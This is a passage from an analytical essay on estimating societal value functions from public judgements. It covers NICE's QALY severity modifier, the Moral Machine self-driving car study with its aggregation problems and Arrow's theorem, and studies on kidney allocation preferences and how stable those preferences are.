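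Averaging the answers also assumes that the gap between being dead and being in full health is the same size for everyone, so that they are all in the same unit. Cheng and colleagues cite recent critics who doubt that such interviews can support comparisons between people. A defender can reply that giving everyone the same scale is a principle of equal treatment, not a finding about how much people enjoy their lives. This is a good reply, but the principle has to be defended on ethical grounds, since the interviews don't test it.

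People can give different answers when asked directly about public priorities than when asked about their own health. OHE reports that in past research and a recent study of its own, many people who considered care at the end of life preferred improving patients' quality of life to extending their lives. The new value set tends to favour extending life. OHE explains that these results don't contradict each other, because the value set comes from questions about respondents' own health, while the end-of-life research asked what the health system should do. But if people who answer both kinds of question disagree with the policy that results from their answers about their own health, describing the value set alone as society's values is misleading.

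### The severity modifier

NICE already corrects the calculation in one respect, through a severity modifier that can give extra weight to QALYs for patients who would otherwise lose a great deal of healthy life. The modifier replaced an earlier rule that favoured treatments for people near the end of life.

NICE measures the loss in two ways. The absolute shortfall is the number of future QALYs a patient loses because of the condition under existing treatment. The proportional shortfall is that loss divided by the QALYs she could expect without the condition. The larger of the two resulting weights applies:

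| Absolute shortfall | Proportional shortfall | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 12 QALYs | Less than 85% | 1 |
| 12 to less than 18 | 85% to less than 95% | 1.2 |
| 18 or more | 95% or more | 1.7 |

For example, a 40-year-old who could expect 30 QALYs without a disease but only 16 with it loses 14, so her treatment gets a weight of 1.2. An 80-year-old whose expected QALYs fall from 5 to 0.2 loses only 4.8, but this is 96% of what he could expect without the disease, so his treatment gets a weight of 1.7. At that weight, a medicine that costs £50,000 per ordinary QALY costs about £29,400 per weighted QALY, which is within the threshold.

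The modifier makes the value function depend on how badly off the patient is, unlike a simple sum of QALYs. But its steps are hard to justify as a description of anyone's values. If a patient's loss rises from 17.9 to 18 QALYs, the weight on her treatment increases by 42%, but a rise from 12 to 17.9 does not change it. A gradual increase would match the idea of severity better, although fixed categories are easier for committees to apply.

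NICE justified the modifier partly by citing public preferences, but the evidence that the public supports this version is weak. OHE says its research, published in December 2025, found that the modifier matches public preferences poorly. OHE has ties to an industry that would benefit from more generous weights, so independent studies would be more convincing. Even strong public support for helping the severely ill would not show that the weights should be 1.2 and 1.7, or that the steps should be at 12 and 18 QALYs.

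The new value set also changes the modifier's inputs, because the expected QALYs of both the patient and a healthy person depend on the value set. NICE reports that, in an analysis of 57 decisions, most treatments would have kept the same weight and two would have received a lower one. The shortfall usually fell for conditions other than cancer, while for cancer the absolute shortfall rose by an average of 0.55 QALYs. OHE points out that NICE used the old scores to set the modifier's overall generosity, so NICE may need to adjust the weights again.

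The modifier is unlikely to help many of the patients who lose most from the switch. Suppose someone with a skin disease loses 0.15 QALYs a year for 40 years under the old value set. Her total loss is 6 QALYs, half the minimum for extra weight. If the new value set reduces the annual loss to 0.1, her total loss falls to 4 QALYs. The estimated benefit of curing her falls by a third, and she is even further from qualifying for extra weight.

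## The Moral Machine experiment on self-driving cars

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology launched the Moral Machine website in June 2016, and it attracted more than two million people. It asked them about the lives of strangers, whereas the British health interviews asked people to judge imagined changes to their own lives. Visitors saw drawings of a self-driving car whose brakes had failed and chose which of two groups it would kill. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) analysed 39.61 million of these decisions from 233 countries and territories in *The Moral Machine experiment*.

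### Nine attributes and two possible answers

Each group had one to five members, drawn from 20 characters that included a girl, an elderly man, a pregnant woman, a doctor, a homeless person, a criminal and a dog. The car could stay on course or swerve. Visitors answered the question "What should the self-driving car do?" by picking one of the two outcomes, and could not answer that it made no difference.

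A session had 13 dilemmas, one of them entirely random. The other 12 included two dilemmas for each of six attributes of the characters: species (humans or pets), number, age, gender, physical fitness and social status. Each dilemma also varied three attributes of the situation: which group would die if the car stayed on course, whether one group was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. Together the nine attributes give about 26 million possible dilemmas. Ordinary surveys can't recruit enough people to test more than two or three attributes at a time.

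Anyone could take part, as often as they liked. About 70% of participants were men, and most users had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties.

### The average marginal component effect

Awad and colleagues summarised each attribute by its average marginal component effect, which is the change in a group's chance of being spared when that attribute changes, averaged over the values of the other attributes. Suppose one group of pedestrians is young and the other elderly, one group is crossing legally and the other jaywalking, and people answer as follows.

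| Dilemma | Spare the young | Spare the elderly |
|---|---|---|
| The young cross legally, the elderly jaywalk | 90% | 10% |
| The young jaywalk, the elderly cross legally | 60% | 40% |

If both dilemmas are equally common, people spare the young 75% of the time and the elderly 25%, so the effect of age is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50. In the first dilemma, they spare the group crossing legally 90% of the time, and in the second, 40%, for an average of 65%. They spare jaywalkers 35% of the time, so the effect of legality is 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30.

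This calculation doesn't assume that people's value functions are additive. Because the website assigned attributes at random, the effect of age can't be due to, say, young characters appearing more often in larger groups. But the effect is not a weight in anybody's value function. An effect of 0.50 could mean that everyone spares the young three times out of four, or that three quarters of people always spare the young and the rest always spare the elderly.

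The average effect also depends on which dilemmas people see. Suppose age has an effect of 0.6 when the crossing has no signals and 0.3 when it has them. The average is 0.45 if half the dilemmas have signals, but 0.54 if a fifth do. The website showed dilemmas without signals more often, so Awad and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for this. They acknowledge that the website's proportions don't match those of real accidents, and nobody knows what the real proportions are.

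### What people chose

The three strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the elderly. The effect of age was 0.49, so people spared the younger group about 74.5% of the time. People also tended to spare those who were crossing legally, people of higher status, fit people and women. The weakest preference was for staying on course. Its effect was 0.06, so about 53% of choices favoured staying on course and 47% favoured swerving.

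Among single characters, people were most likely to spare a baby, a girl, a boy or a pregnant woman. They spared criminals less often than dogs but more often than cats.

Respondents' age, education, gender, income, politics and religion made little difference to their preferences, and none of these reversed a preference. For example, both men and women favoured female characters, though women did so more strongly.

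Countries differed more. Awad and colleagues grouped 130 countries by their nine effects into three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and many European countries. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and people there had a much weaker preference for the young. The Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some territories with French influence. People there had a weaker preference for humans over pets, and stronger preferences for women, the young, the fit and people of high status.

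The clusters are unlikely to be the result of chance or translation, because they broadly match an existing map of world cultures and also appeared among users who looked only at the pictures. Chance was a concern because a clustering procedure will find clusters in almost any data, and some countries had barely more than 100 respondents. Awad and colleagues standardised the effects before comparing countries, so the clusters show how countries differ, but not how large the differences are.

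### From choices to value functions

Two teams used the data to estimate value functions. Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, describe each outcome by 18 attributes of the people it would save, such as how many are young, female or doctors. A respondent has a weight for each attribute, and the value of an outcome is the weighted sum. If U is the value of swerving minus the value of staying, then

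probability of swerving = 1/(1 + e^(–U)).

She swerves 50% of the time when U is 0, about 73% when U is 1, and about 95% when U is 3.

Thirteen answers are too few to estimate 18 weights for one person. Kim and colleagues therefore assume that the weights of people in the same group, such as a country, follow a bell-shaped distribution around the group's average. They estimate the average, how much people vary around it, and which weights tend to go together. Someone who saves babies probably also gives a high weight to pregnancy, so an answer about babies also helps estimate the weight on pregnancy.

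Kim and colleagues used each respondent's first eight answers to predict the other five. Their model's predictions improved as the sample grew from 4 people to 128, but those of a model that treated each person separately did not. Their model also passed a test on response times, which they had not used to build it. In 22,451 judgements from the United States, people took longer over dilemmas in which the model gave the two outcomes nearly equal chances of being chosen. This is good evidence that the weights capture something about how people decide.

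Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, wanted a car to be able to act on the results. They used 18,254,285 choices by 1,303,778 people, or about 14 each. Their method has four steps:

1. Ask people to choose between pairs of outcomes.
2. Estimate an additive value function for each person.
3. Combine these functions into one model of the whole population.
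4. When a car faces a dilemma, use the combined model to predict how people would rank the available outcomes, and apply a voting rule to the predicted rankings.

Voting rules often pick different winners. Plurality voting counts only first choices, for example, while the Borda count gives points for every position in a ranking. In the model used by Noothigattu and colleagues, each outcome has an average value, and people's rankings vary randomly around those averages in the same way for every outcome. The researchers prove that the outcome with the highest average value always wins or ties for first place under any voting rule that treats all voters alike and all outcomes alike, and never penalises an outcome for moving up somebody's ranking. The car can therefore calculate one weighted sum for each outcome and choose the highest, without simulating an election.

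This result concerns rankings generated by the combined model, not the real voters' rankings. If step 3 misrepresents a divided population, every voting rule will produce the same wrong outcome.

### An average that nobody holds

The simplest way to combine additive functions is to average their weights. Suppose half the population gives youth a weight of +2 and the other half, which thinks the elderly deserve protection, gives it –2. The average weight is 0. If everyone also gives staying on course a weight of 0.1, a car that follows the average weights will stay on course whether the young or the elderly are in its way, even though everyone thinks age matters 20 times as much as whether the car swerves.

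This society does not consider age unimportant, although ignoring age may be a fair compromise between the two halves because neither imposes its view on the other. The bell-shaped distribution in Kim and colleagues' model can give the same false impression, because it assumes that views near the average are the most common, even if hardly anyone holds them.

Averaging can also overrule a majority. If 60% of people give youth a weight of +1 and 40% give it –2, the average is 0.6 × 1 – 0.4 × 2 = –0.2, so the car spares the elderly. The size of a weight in these models reflects how consistently someone chooses. In Noothigattu and colleagues' version, a person with a weight of 1 picks the young about 84% of the time when nothing else differs, and a person with a weight of –2 picks the elderly about 98% of the time. The second person may care more, which might justify counting their view more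 heavily, but they may also just have paid more attention when answering.

We could remove this advantage by scaling everyone's weights to the same size. The average would then be 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2, and the car would spare the young. This assumes that everyone cares equally about the choice. Like the common scale for health, this assumption is a principle of equal treatment that we can't test from people's choices.

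### What Arrow's theorem implies

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule can have certain attractive properties all at once. Suppose there are at least three options and a finite number of voters, who may rank the options in any order. Arrow required the rule to produce a complete and transitive collective ranking from every possible set of individual rankings. He also imposed three conditions:

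- If everyone ranks a above b, the collective ranking does too.
- The collective ranking of a and b depends only on how individuals rank those two.
- No single voter's preferences always prevail.

No rule satisfies all of these requirements. Majority voting fails because majority preferences can form a cycle. Suppose one third of voters rank three outcomes a, b, c from best to worst, another third rank them b, c, a, and the rest rank them c, a, b. Two thirds then prefer a to b, two thirds prefer b to c, and two thirds prefer c to a. No value function can represent these majority preferences, because a would have to score higher than itself.

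The Borda count avoids circles but violates the second condition. It gives an outcome one point for each outcome a voter ranks below it. In an example from Noothigattu and colleagues, half the voters rank five outcomes x, u, v, y, w and the other half rank them y, w, x, u, v. One voter of each type together give x 4 + 2 = 6 points and y 1 + 4 = 5, so x wins. If u and v become impossible, x gets 2 + 0 = 2 points and y gets 1 + 2 = 3, so y wins, although nobody has changed their mind about x and y. A car that used this rule could change its choice between two groups of pedestrians because a third route was blocked.

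Arrow's theorem is compatible with societies having values and with some ways of combining judgements being better than others. It doesn't apply to a single choice between two outcomes, where majority voting works well, though circles can still appear when a car makes a series of such choices. The theorem also assumes that the rule uses only rankings. It doesn't apply to averaging weights, which also uses the size of each person's weights, but then someone has to justify comparing those sizes between people. Nor does it apply to Noothigattu and colleagues' combined model, which allows only some patterns of disagreement. They prove that in their model, removing options can't cause reversals like the one above when the Borda count is used. But the model can't represent the three-way circle, and at best gives all three outcomes the same average value.

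People may also answer dishonestly if they expect cars to act on their answers. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022), which extends this voting method, leaves open how to keep people from gaining by lying about their preferences or voting several times. A carmaker or a campaign group could easily vote several times on a website that lets people play repeatedly.

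### Judgements that an additive formula missed

In *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) tested how well an additive formula fits about 15.2 million decisions between two groups of pedestrians. They also trained a neural network, a program that can learn very complicated patterns from examples, on the same decisions. If the network predicts people's choices better than the formula does, the formula must be missing something systematic.

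Agrawal and colleagues found it misleading to look for the dilemmas in which a formula's predictions differ most from the data, which is the usual method. In the dilemma with the largest difference, 99.4% of 649 responses were to sacrifice four people to save a dog and three cats. In 44 similar dilemmas, the share was only 11% to 26%. They call this result noise, but random variation among independent respondents could hardly produce it. A recording error or a few people answering repeatedly seems more likely. Agrawal and colleagues therefore compared the formula with the network, which had learned from all the dilemmas and predicted about 17% for this one.

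The comparison revealed an error in the formula, which gave each character a value and subtracted penalties for jaywalking and for making the car swerve. When a jaywalking human was in the car's path and an animal was crossing legally on the other side, the two penalties together could outweigh the difference in value between human and animal. In one such dilemma, the formula predicted that 70% of people would let the human die, but only 30% did. Agrawal and colleagues added a rule that favours humans whenever the choice is between humans and animals, then kept adding rules and interactions until the formula predicted about as well as the network.

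| Model | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Values of characters only | 71.9% |
| Values plus penalties for swerving and jaywalking | 75.6% |
| The same with further rules and interactions | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |
| Most common answer to each dilemma | 80.4% |

The last row is a generous upper limit, because Agrawal and colleagues calculated it from the same answers it predicts. No single formula for the whole population can exceed it, since people disagree about the same dilemma.

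The interactions and extra rules improved accuracy by only 1.2 percentage points, so the additive formula was already a good approximation on average. But it could still be badly wrong about particular cases, such as the one it missed by 40 points. Anderson had likewise warned that a high correlation can hide such errors. Rare cases are the ones that matter for a self-driving car, because every dilemma of this sort is rare.

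Agrawal and colleagues then published their predictions, ran new experiments, and confirmed three of the patterns. The first was that people chose to save a criminal over a dog 11% to 28% less often than they chose to save other humans over a dog. The rule that favours humans therefore needed an exception for criminals.

Another pattern concerned children who jaywalk. If an adult woman is added to each side of a choice between a girl and an old woman, the two additions cancel out in an additive formula, so people's choices shouldn't change. Their choices mostly stayed the same when the girl was crossing legally. But when she was jaywalking, people were less willing to save her side if an adult was with her. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that people don't hold children responsible for breaking the law. Respondents may also have blamed the adult for leading the child into the road. The experiment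 found three of the four differences they had predicted, and no significant difference in seven of the eight comparisons where they had expected none.

The last pattern appeared when there was no signal to show who was crossing legally. People treated a woman or an athlete in the car's path as if they were halfway between a law-abiding pedestrian and a jaywalker, but treated a man or a large person almost like a jaywalker. It looks as if people gave the benefit of the doubt only to those they already preferred to save. A formula that includes this interaction predicts choices more accurately, but partly by reproducing a bias that many respondents would be embarrassed to find in themselves.

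### Letting people choose equality

A respondent who thinks gender should make no difference still has to save either the men or the women. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, suspected that by forcing such choices the website had created some of the preferences it appeared to find. They recruited 2,352 people in Britain and the United States, in samples designed to resemble each country's population. They asked about each attribute separately and in general terms, for example whether cars should kill the elderly to save children or the reverse. A randomly chosen half had only these two options, while the others could also choose to treat both groups equally.

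When people had only two options, the results resembled those of the Moral Machine, and 87.7% chose to save women rather than men. When a third option let people treat both groups equally, 97.9% chose it for men and women, and about 80% chose it for children and the elderly. Equal treatment was the most common answer for every attribute except the number of lives. Because people were randomly assigned to see two or three options, the third option must have caused the change.

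The result is easy to explain if most people only slightly prefer to save women, or if they feel they need some reason to choose and so follow the convention of "women and children first". A forced choice shows the direction of a preference but not its strength. Awad and colleagues had described the preference for women as weak. The 87.7% figure is so high partly because Bigman and Gray's question mentioned no other difference between the groups.

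A value function can represent equality by giving an attribute such as gender a weight of zero. The defect was in how the experiment elicited values, which made it hard for people to express a weight of zero. Awad and colleagues reply that respondents could have ignored age, for example, and decided each dilemma by its other attributes. If millions had done so, the effect of age would have been close to zero. This is correct, but it is a lot to expect of people who are playing a game and have no reason to think that consistently ignoring age is an option.

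Their other objection is stronger. In Bigman and Gray's first study, only the two unequal options mentioned killing. Awad and colleagues point out that the equal option could just as well be described as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately, which sounds much worse. In a second study, Bigman and Gray reworded the equal option as deciding whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. This lowered support for equality by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions. But 92.6% still wanted cars to ignore gender, 88.8% fitness and 84.7% status, while 53.1% now wanted cars to favour people who obey the law.

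In a third study, 993 Americans chose between two cars. The first car's decisions depended only on features of the situation, such as the number of lives and whether the car would have to swerve. The second car's decisions also depended on personal features such as age, gender and status. The first car was chosen by 89.9% of participants. This question avoids some of the problem with the wording, because both cars sometimes kill people, but it groups all the personal features together. Someone who would like cars to favour children might have rejected the second car because it also favoured the rich.

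Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data from sliders that some users moved after the 13 dilemmas to show how much each attribute should matter. The middle position meant equality. Among 585,531 people, this was the most common position for gender, fitness, social status, swerving, and passengers against pedestrians, although the same users' choices in the dilemmas had favoured people of high status. But most people favoured humans, larger numbers, the young and the law-abiding on the sliders too.

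Each slider started at a position estimated from the user's own choices, not in the middle, which may have encouraged people to stay near it. More than 99% moved at least one slider, but they may not have moved them far enough. Still, both teams' evidence indicates that people don't want cars to consider gender, fitness or status. Their results differ mainly on age. A slider lets people express a mild preference for children, and some of those people would probably choose "treat equally" if the only alternatives were to save one group or the other every time.

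### Who chose to play

With tens of millions of decisions, random error is tiny. The standard error for the effect of age was 0.0008. But collecting more decisions doesn't make an unrepresentative sample representative. Awad and colleagues reweighted their American data to match the census by age, gender, income and education, and only the preference for pedestrians changed much. This is reassuring, but reweighting assumes that people who visited the site judge like people from the same demographic groups who didn't.

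Bigman and Gray's two-option condition is a better check, because it reproduced the main pattern in samples that were closer to representative. It suggests that self-selection distorted the British and American results less than the missing option did, but it provides no evidence about the other countries. *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* reports seven studies designed to replicate the Moral Machine, with more than 12,000 decisions by people in the United States and Denmark. These studies also examine whether people's perspective affects their choices, which the original website didn't test.

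Awad and colleagues suggest that their respondents resemble the people most likely to buy self-driving cars. That would make the data useful to a manufacturer. But the cars will also affect pedestrians who never buy one, including elderly people who were unlikely to visit the site and whom its users tended to sacrifice.

All these studies use imagined accidents in which the car knows everyone's age and occupation and exactly who will die. Real cars would have to act on probabilities, and people might accept a slightly higher risk to an old man more readily than his certain death. They may also react differently to a car's decision than to a question. *Event-related potentials reveal incongruent behavior of autonomous vehicles*, a 2025 study that reused the original pictures, showed participants a car's supposed decision after they had made their own and recorded their brain responses when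 the two conflicted. This is a little closer to the kind of test Held wanted, although nobody was in danger.

### Whether prejudiced preferences should count

Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019) argue in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* that facts about what people prefer don't by themselves establish what is right, so designers couldn't infer that cars should sacrifice the poor even if better sampling and fairer questions still showed that most people wanted this. They also point out that the Moral Machine left out race. Including race might have revealed racial prejudice, which few people would want in a car, but leaving it out was also an ethical decision. The resulting formula is an incomplete description of the public's values, and it provides no reason for counting some of them and excluding others.

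Officials have some democratic reason to follow public views they find distasteful when the public has thought about a policy and will live under it. That reason is much weaker when the views come from quick choices in a game and the people who would lose by the policy are a minority. The data also suggest that some preferences reflect existing injustice. Awad and colleagues found that people in countries with greater economic inequality treated characters of high and low status more unequally. Programming that preference into cars would give the poor less protection where they are already worst off.

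In the 1970s, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin proposed counting what people want for themselves but not what they want to happen to others. He argued that counting the latter could let prejudice into a calculation meant to treat everyone as equals. This filter would remove too much from the Moral Machine's data, because nearly every answer concerns what should happen to other people. It would exclude even the preference for saving five lives rather than one. To keep that preference and discard the preference for saving executives over homeless people, a designer needs a moral principle about which attributes may count.

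Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving issued rules for self-driving cars in 2017. As Awad and colleagues report, Rule 9 prohibits any distinction between potential victims by personal features such as age. In a value function, those attributes would have a weight of zero, whatever a survey found. The rule leaves open whether cars may sacrifice a few people to save many. Rule 7 gives human life priority over animal life, with no exception for criminals.

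Awad and colleagues accept that governments needn't follow public opinion, but sensibly warn that a government that adopts Rule 9 will have to explain itself when a car kills children it could have saved. Bigman and Gray's results suggest that this may be easier than the Moral Machine data imply, since about 80% of their respondents chose to treat children and the elderly equally when given that option. But the case for ignoring gender or status doesn't depend on such a majority. Rule 9 would have been just as justified if 80% had wanted cars to spare the rich, although it would have been harder to pass.

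## Deciding who receives a donated organ

There are too few donated organs, so transplant services have to choose who gets the next one. They can't ignore patients' personal features, as designers of self-driving cars can by following Germany's Rule 9. Researchers have estimated a value function for kidney patients from the public's choices and tested it in simulations. The United States has used an official value function to rank real candidates for lungs since March 2023.

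### Breaking ties in a kidney exchange

Many people with kidney failure have a friend or relative who is willing to give them a kidney but isn't compatible. A kidney exchange lets such pairs swap donors. Suppose one patient has type A blood and a type B donor, while two other patients each have type B blood and a type A donor. The first pair can swap with either of the others, but not both, so one type B patient goes without a kidney. Either swap gives two transplants, so a program that maximises the number of transplants has no basis for choosing between the two type B patients.

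Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, used public judgements to break such ties. They first asked 100 people on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, which attributes a kidney policy morally ought to consider and which to ignore. Eighty responses favoured considering age and 10 were against. Health-related behaviour, such as drinking, had 53 in favour and 5 against, and general health had 44 in favour and 9 against. Only 18 responses favoured considering a patient's dependents. The instructions had mentioned age as an example, which probably increased its count.

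The researchers kept the three most popular attributes and gave each two levels. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. This makes eight profiles and 28 possible pairs. Another 289 people chose between the patients in every pair, for a total of 8,092 choices.

### The Bradley-Terry model

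The Bradley-Terry model converts choices between pairs into scores. Each patient i has a positive score pᵢ, and the probability that people choose i over j is

P(i over j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ).

In an example from Freedman and colleagues, 100 people compare each pair of three patients. Sixty-three choose a over b, 58 choose b over c, and 72 choose a over c. If a's score is fixed at 1, the best-fitting scores for b and c are 0.57 and 0.40. With these scores, the model predicts 64%, 59% and 71% for the same three choices.

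The model can't match all three percentages exactly, because it has only two adjustable numbers. The odds of choosing a over b are 63/37, or about 1.70, and the odds of choosing b over c are 58/42, or about 1.38. Under the model, the odds of choosing a over c are the product of these, about 2.35, which is a probability of 70%. The actual figure is 72%, and the difference is small enough to be chance. If most people had chosen c over a, no set of scores could have reproduced the three majorities.

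With log pᵢ – log pⱼ as the difference in value between the two options, this is the same equation that Kim and colleagues used for self-driving cars. The eight kidney profiles received these scores:

| Age | Drinking | Other health | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Rare | Healthy | 1.000 |
| 30 | Rare | Cancer | 0.236 |
| 30 | Frequent | Healthy | 0.103 |
| 70 | Rare | Healthy | 0.070 |
| 30 | Frequent | Cancer | 0.036 |
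| 70 | Rare | Cancer | 0.024 |
| 70 | Frequent | Healthy | 0.011 |
| 70 | Frequent | Cancer | 0.003 |

Since each profile has its own score, the table also shows whether the attributes interact. Being 70 instead of 30 multiplies the score by 0.07 to 0.11, depending on the other two attributes. Frequent drinking multiplies it by 0.10 to 0.16, and cancer by 0.24 to 0.35. If each multiplier were constant, the logarithms of the scores would be exactly additive. The multipliers vary little enough that an additive function is a good approximation for the group, although individuals may have judged differently.

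Like the weights in the self-driving car models, the scores measure how reliably people choose, not how important they think the difference is. People would choose the first patient in the table over the second about 81% of the time, since 1/1.236 ≈ 0.81. If everyone considered cancer in remission a trivial disadvantage but still chose the patient without it, the second patient's score would fall almost to zero. Freedman and colleagues warn against concluding that saving the first patient is more than four times as important as saving the second.

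### Who received a kidney in the simulations

Participants never had to choose between, say, two patients with high scores and three with low scores, so Freedman and colleagues did not let the scores reduce the number of transplants. Their program first finds the largest possible number of transplants, then picks the solution with the highest total score among those that achieve it. This is a lexical rule that compares solutions by the number of patients first and uses the patients' profiles only to break ties. Ties are common because the number of patients is always a whole number, so the profiles often affect the choice.

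In 20 simulations of five years of daily matching, the program matched about 61.7% of pairs overall, with or without the scores. Every profile had roughly the same chance of being matched without the scores, but when the program used them, patients with the best profile were matched almost twice as often as those with the worst.

Nearly all of this difference affected pairs that are hard to match because the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB. Type O patients can receive only type O kidneys, which can also go to patients of any other blood type. Easily matched pairs did well under both versions. Although the rule only broke ties, it largely determined whether some type O patients got a kidney.

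Freedman and colleagues then replaced the scores with numbers from 1 down to 0.993 that kept the profiles in the same order. The results hardly changed, so an ordinal scale was enough in this setting. In a real exchange, patients can be any age and drink any amount, so their order would depend on how many years of age offset how many drinks, and an ordinal scale might not be enough. The researchers don't recommend using their results in practice. They would want doctors, patients and donors to take part, and those making the judgements to know facts such as the prognosis for skin cancer in remission.

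### Asking about the same patients again

Each participant judged each pair once, so the study couldn't show whether they would give the same answer on another day. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested this by asking people to choose between kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs recurred in every session, with the patients and attributes in a different order. The analysis covers the participants who answered at least half the questions, 19 in the paper's first study and 52 in its second.

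People gave the same answer at least 99% of the time on some of the recurring pairs, but four pairs divided the participants. In one, patient A would gain 10 years of life and be able to work 20 hours a week after the transplant, had one elderly dependent, had waited five years and was underweight. Patient B would gain 20 years and be able to work 40 hours a week, had no dependents, had waited three years and was obese. Participants chose A 52.9% of the time.

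For these four pairs, an average of 10% to 14% of a person's answers differed from their more common answer. This measure makes people look more consistent than they are from one day to the next. If 14% of someone's answers differ from their more common answer, two of their answers picked at random will disagree about 24% of the time (2 × 0.14 × 0.86). Only 5 of the 52 people in the second study never changed an answer to a recurring pair.

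Haste doesn't seem to explain the changes. For the pair just described, people took 13.7 seconds on average when they gave a different answer from their usual one, and 9.1 seconds when they gave their usual one. The number of differences between the patients doesn't explain the changes either, since the patients in one of the easy pairs also differed in all five attributes.

The best predictor of how stable a participant's answers were was the gap between the two patients' scores. Boerstler and colleagues estimated an additive function for each participant and used her weights to calculate this gap. For the controversial pairs in the second study, its correlation with stability was 0.43. Part of the correlation may be built in, because the recurring pairs were among the choices used to estimate the weights, and switching between two patients would bring their estimated scores closer together.

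### Noise around a stable function

One explanation is that each person has a stable value function but makes random errors when applying it. The Bradley-Terry model has this form when fitted to one person. It predicts that the person will almost always choose the higher-scoring option when the scores are far apart, and will choose each option about half the time when the scores are equal. Boerstler and colleagues found roughly this pattern.

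They also report evidence that people change their value functions between sessions. They trained a separate statistical model on each session and checked how often two models would choose the same patient, over all possible pairs.

| Models compared | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Different sessions, imaginary person with a fixed rule | 88.3% | 88.6% |
| Different sessions, same participant | 80.9% | 79.6% |
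| Different participants, all sessions | 75.2% | 73.4% |

Models of the same participant, each based on one session, agreed less often than models of an imaginary person who applied a fixed rule without error, and only about six percentage points more often than models of different people. Neither comparison shows whether participants' weights changed between sessions. Models of a real person with fixed weights who made random errors would also agree less often than those of the imaginary person. The models of different people used data from all their sessions, so they had less random error than the same-person models. A better comparison would simulate people who have fixed weights and make errors at the observed rate. If models of real participants still agreed less often than models of these simulated people, the participants' weights had probably changed.

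An investigator can reduce random errors by asking more questions and averaging the answers. But if a participant is still working out what she values, the average mixes views she has abandoned with the one she eventually reaches.

Asking more questions can also be less efficient than it seems. Some surveys use active learning, which picks each new question based on earlier answers, to learn as much as possible. According to *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024), the method's assumptions may not hold for moral preferences. Choices between patients with nearly equal scores reveal the most about someone's weights, as Boerstler and colleagues point out, but people's answers to them are also the least stable.

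### Values formed during the task

Interviews provide better evidence that people form some of their values while making decisions. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) asked 20 Americans to imagine helping a hospital committee write rules for allocating kidneys. The participants said which attributes should matter, then chose between the patients in each of three pairs and explained their choices.

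Four of the 20 participants changed their minds about an attribute during the interview. One had said that the hours a patient could work should not count, but then used them as a sign of quality of life after the transplant. This change came from a new reason rather than random error. Six participants doubted their answers, and some said that more information about the patients might change them. However, the interviewers kept asking for reasons, and two of the three pairs were controversial ones from Boerstler and colleagues' study. People may revise their views less often when they answer easier questions without an interviewer.

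Half the participants used thresholds or other non-linear rules. Some considered only whether a patient had dependents, so a second child made no difference. Others counted waiting time only once it reached five years, after the interviewers had told them that people on dialysis live five to ten years on average. Keswani and colleagues treat thresholds as evidence against additive models. Thresholds rule out a fixed value per child or per year, but they are compatible with an additive function whose scores rise in steps.

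Similarly, one participant said they put more weight on waiting time when the patients were alike in other ways. A fixed weight would have the same effect, since a difference in waiting time is more likely to decide the choice when the patients differ little otherwise. But the participants who counted children only if the children were young, or only if the patient was young, described a real interaction between attributes.

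A more serious problem for value functions is the habit of ignoring small differences. One participant put years of life first and looked at dependents only if the years were close. Suppose "close" means a difference of less than five years, and consider three patients:

| Patient | Years gained | Dependents |
|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 2 |
| Y | 13 | 1 |
| Z | 16 | 0 |

X and Y are close in years, so X beats Y on dependents, and Y beats Z for the same reason. But Z beats X by six years. The choices form a circle, so no value function can represent them, however many interactions it includes. Someone who followed this rule would still give the same answers every day.

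### A model that learns people's rules

Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, tried to build such rules into a model. The model learns how each participant converts the level of each attribute into a score. This conversion can include a threshold or depend on another attribute. The model then adds up each patient's scores and uses the difference between the two patients' totals to predict the participant's choice.

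In the model fitted to one participant in Boerstler and colleagues' first study, going from no dependents to one mattered much more than going from one to two, and extra years of life counted only if the patient had no dependents. An ordinary linear model missed both patterns but predicted almost as well, with 76% accuracy compared with 78% for the new model. Averaged over participants, both models were 90% accurate in the first study. In the second, the new model was 90% accurate and the linear model 89%.

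The new model may describe people's reasoning more faithfully, but its accuracy on real choices is hardly evidence of that. The evidence from simulated people is stronger, because the researchers knew which rules they had programmed. In the simulations, the new model recovered thresholds and was 89% accurate, compared with 85% for the linear model. The new model still gives each patient a single total score, so it can't reproduce the circle of X, Y and Z.

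Random error around a fairly stable function seems the better explanation for most of the changed answers, since people changed their answers mostly on close choices and almost never on easy ones. It explains the interviews poorly, because some people there were still deciding which attributes should count at all. Investigators could distinguish random error from this kind of uncertainty by letting participants think through the attributes before repeating the choices. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) partly does this by repeating six kidney choices and asking participants at the end to describe their strategies and rank eight attributes by influence. A mismatch between the ranking and the choices could reveal people whose answers did not reflect the values they endorsed.

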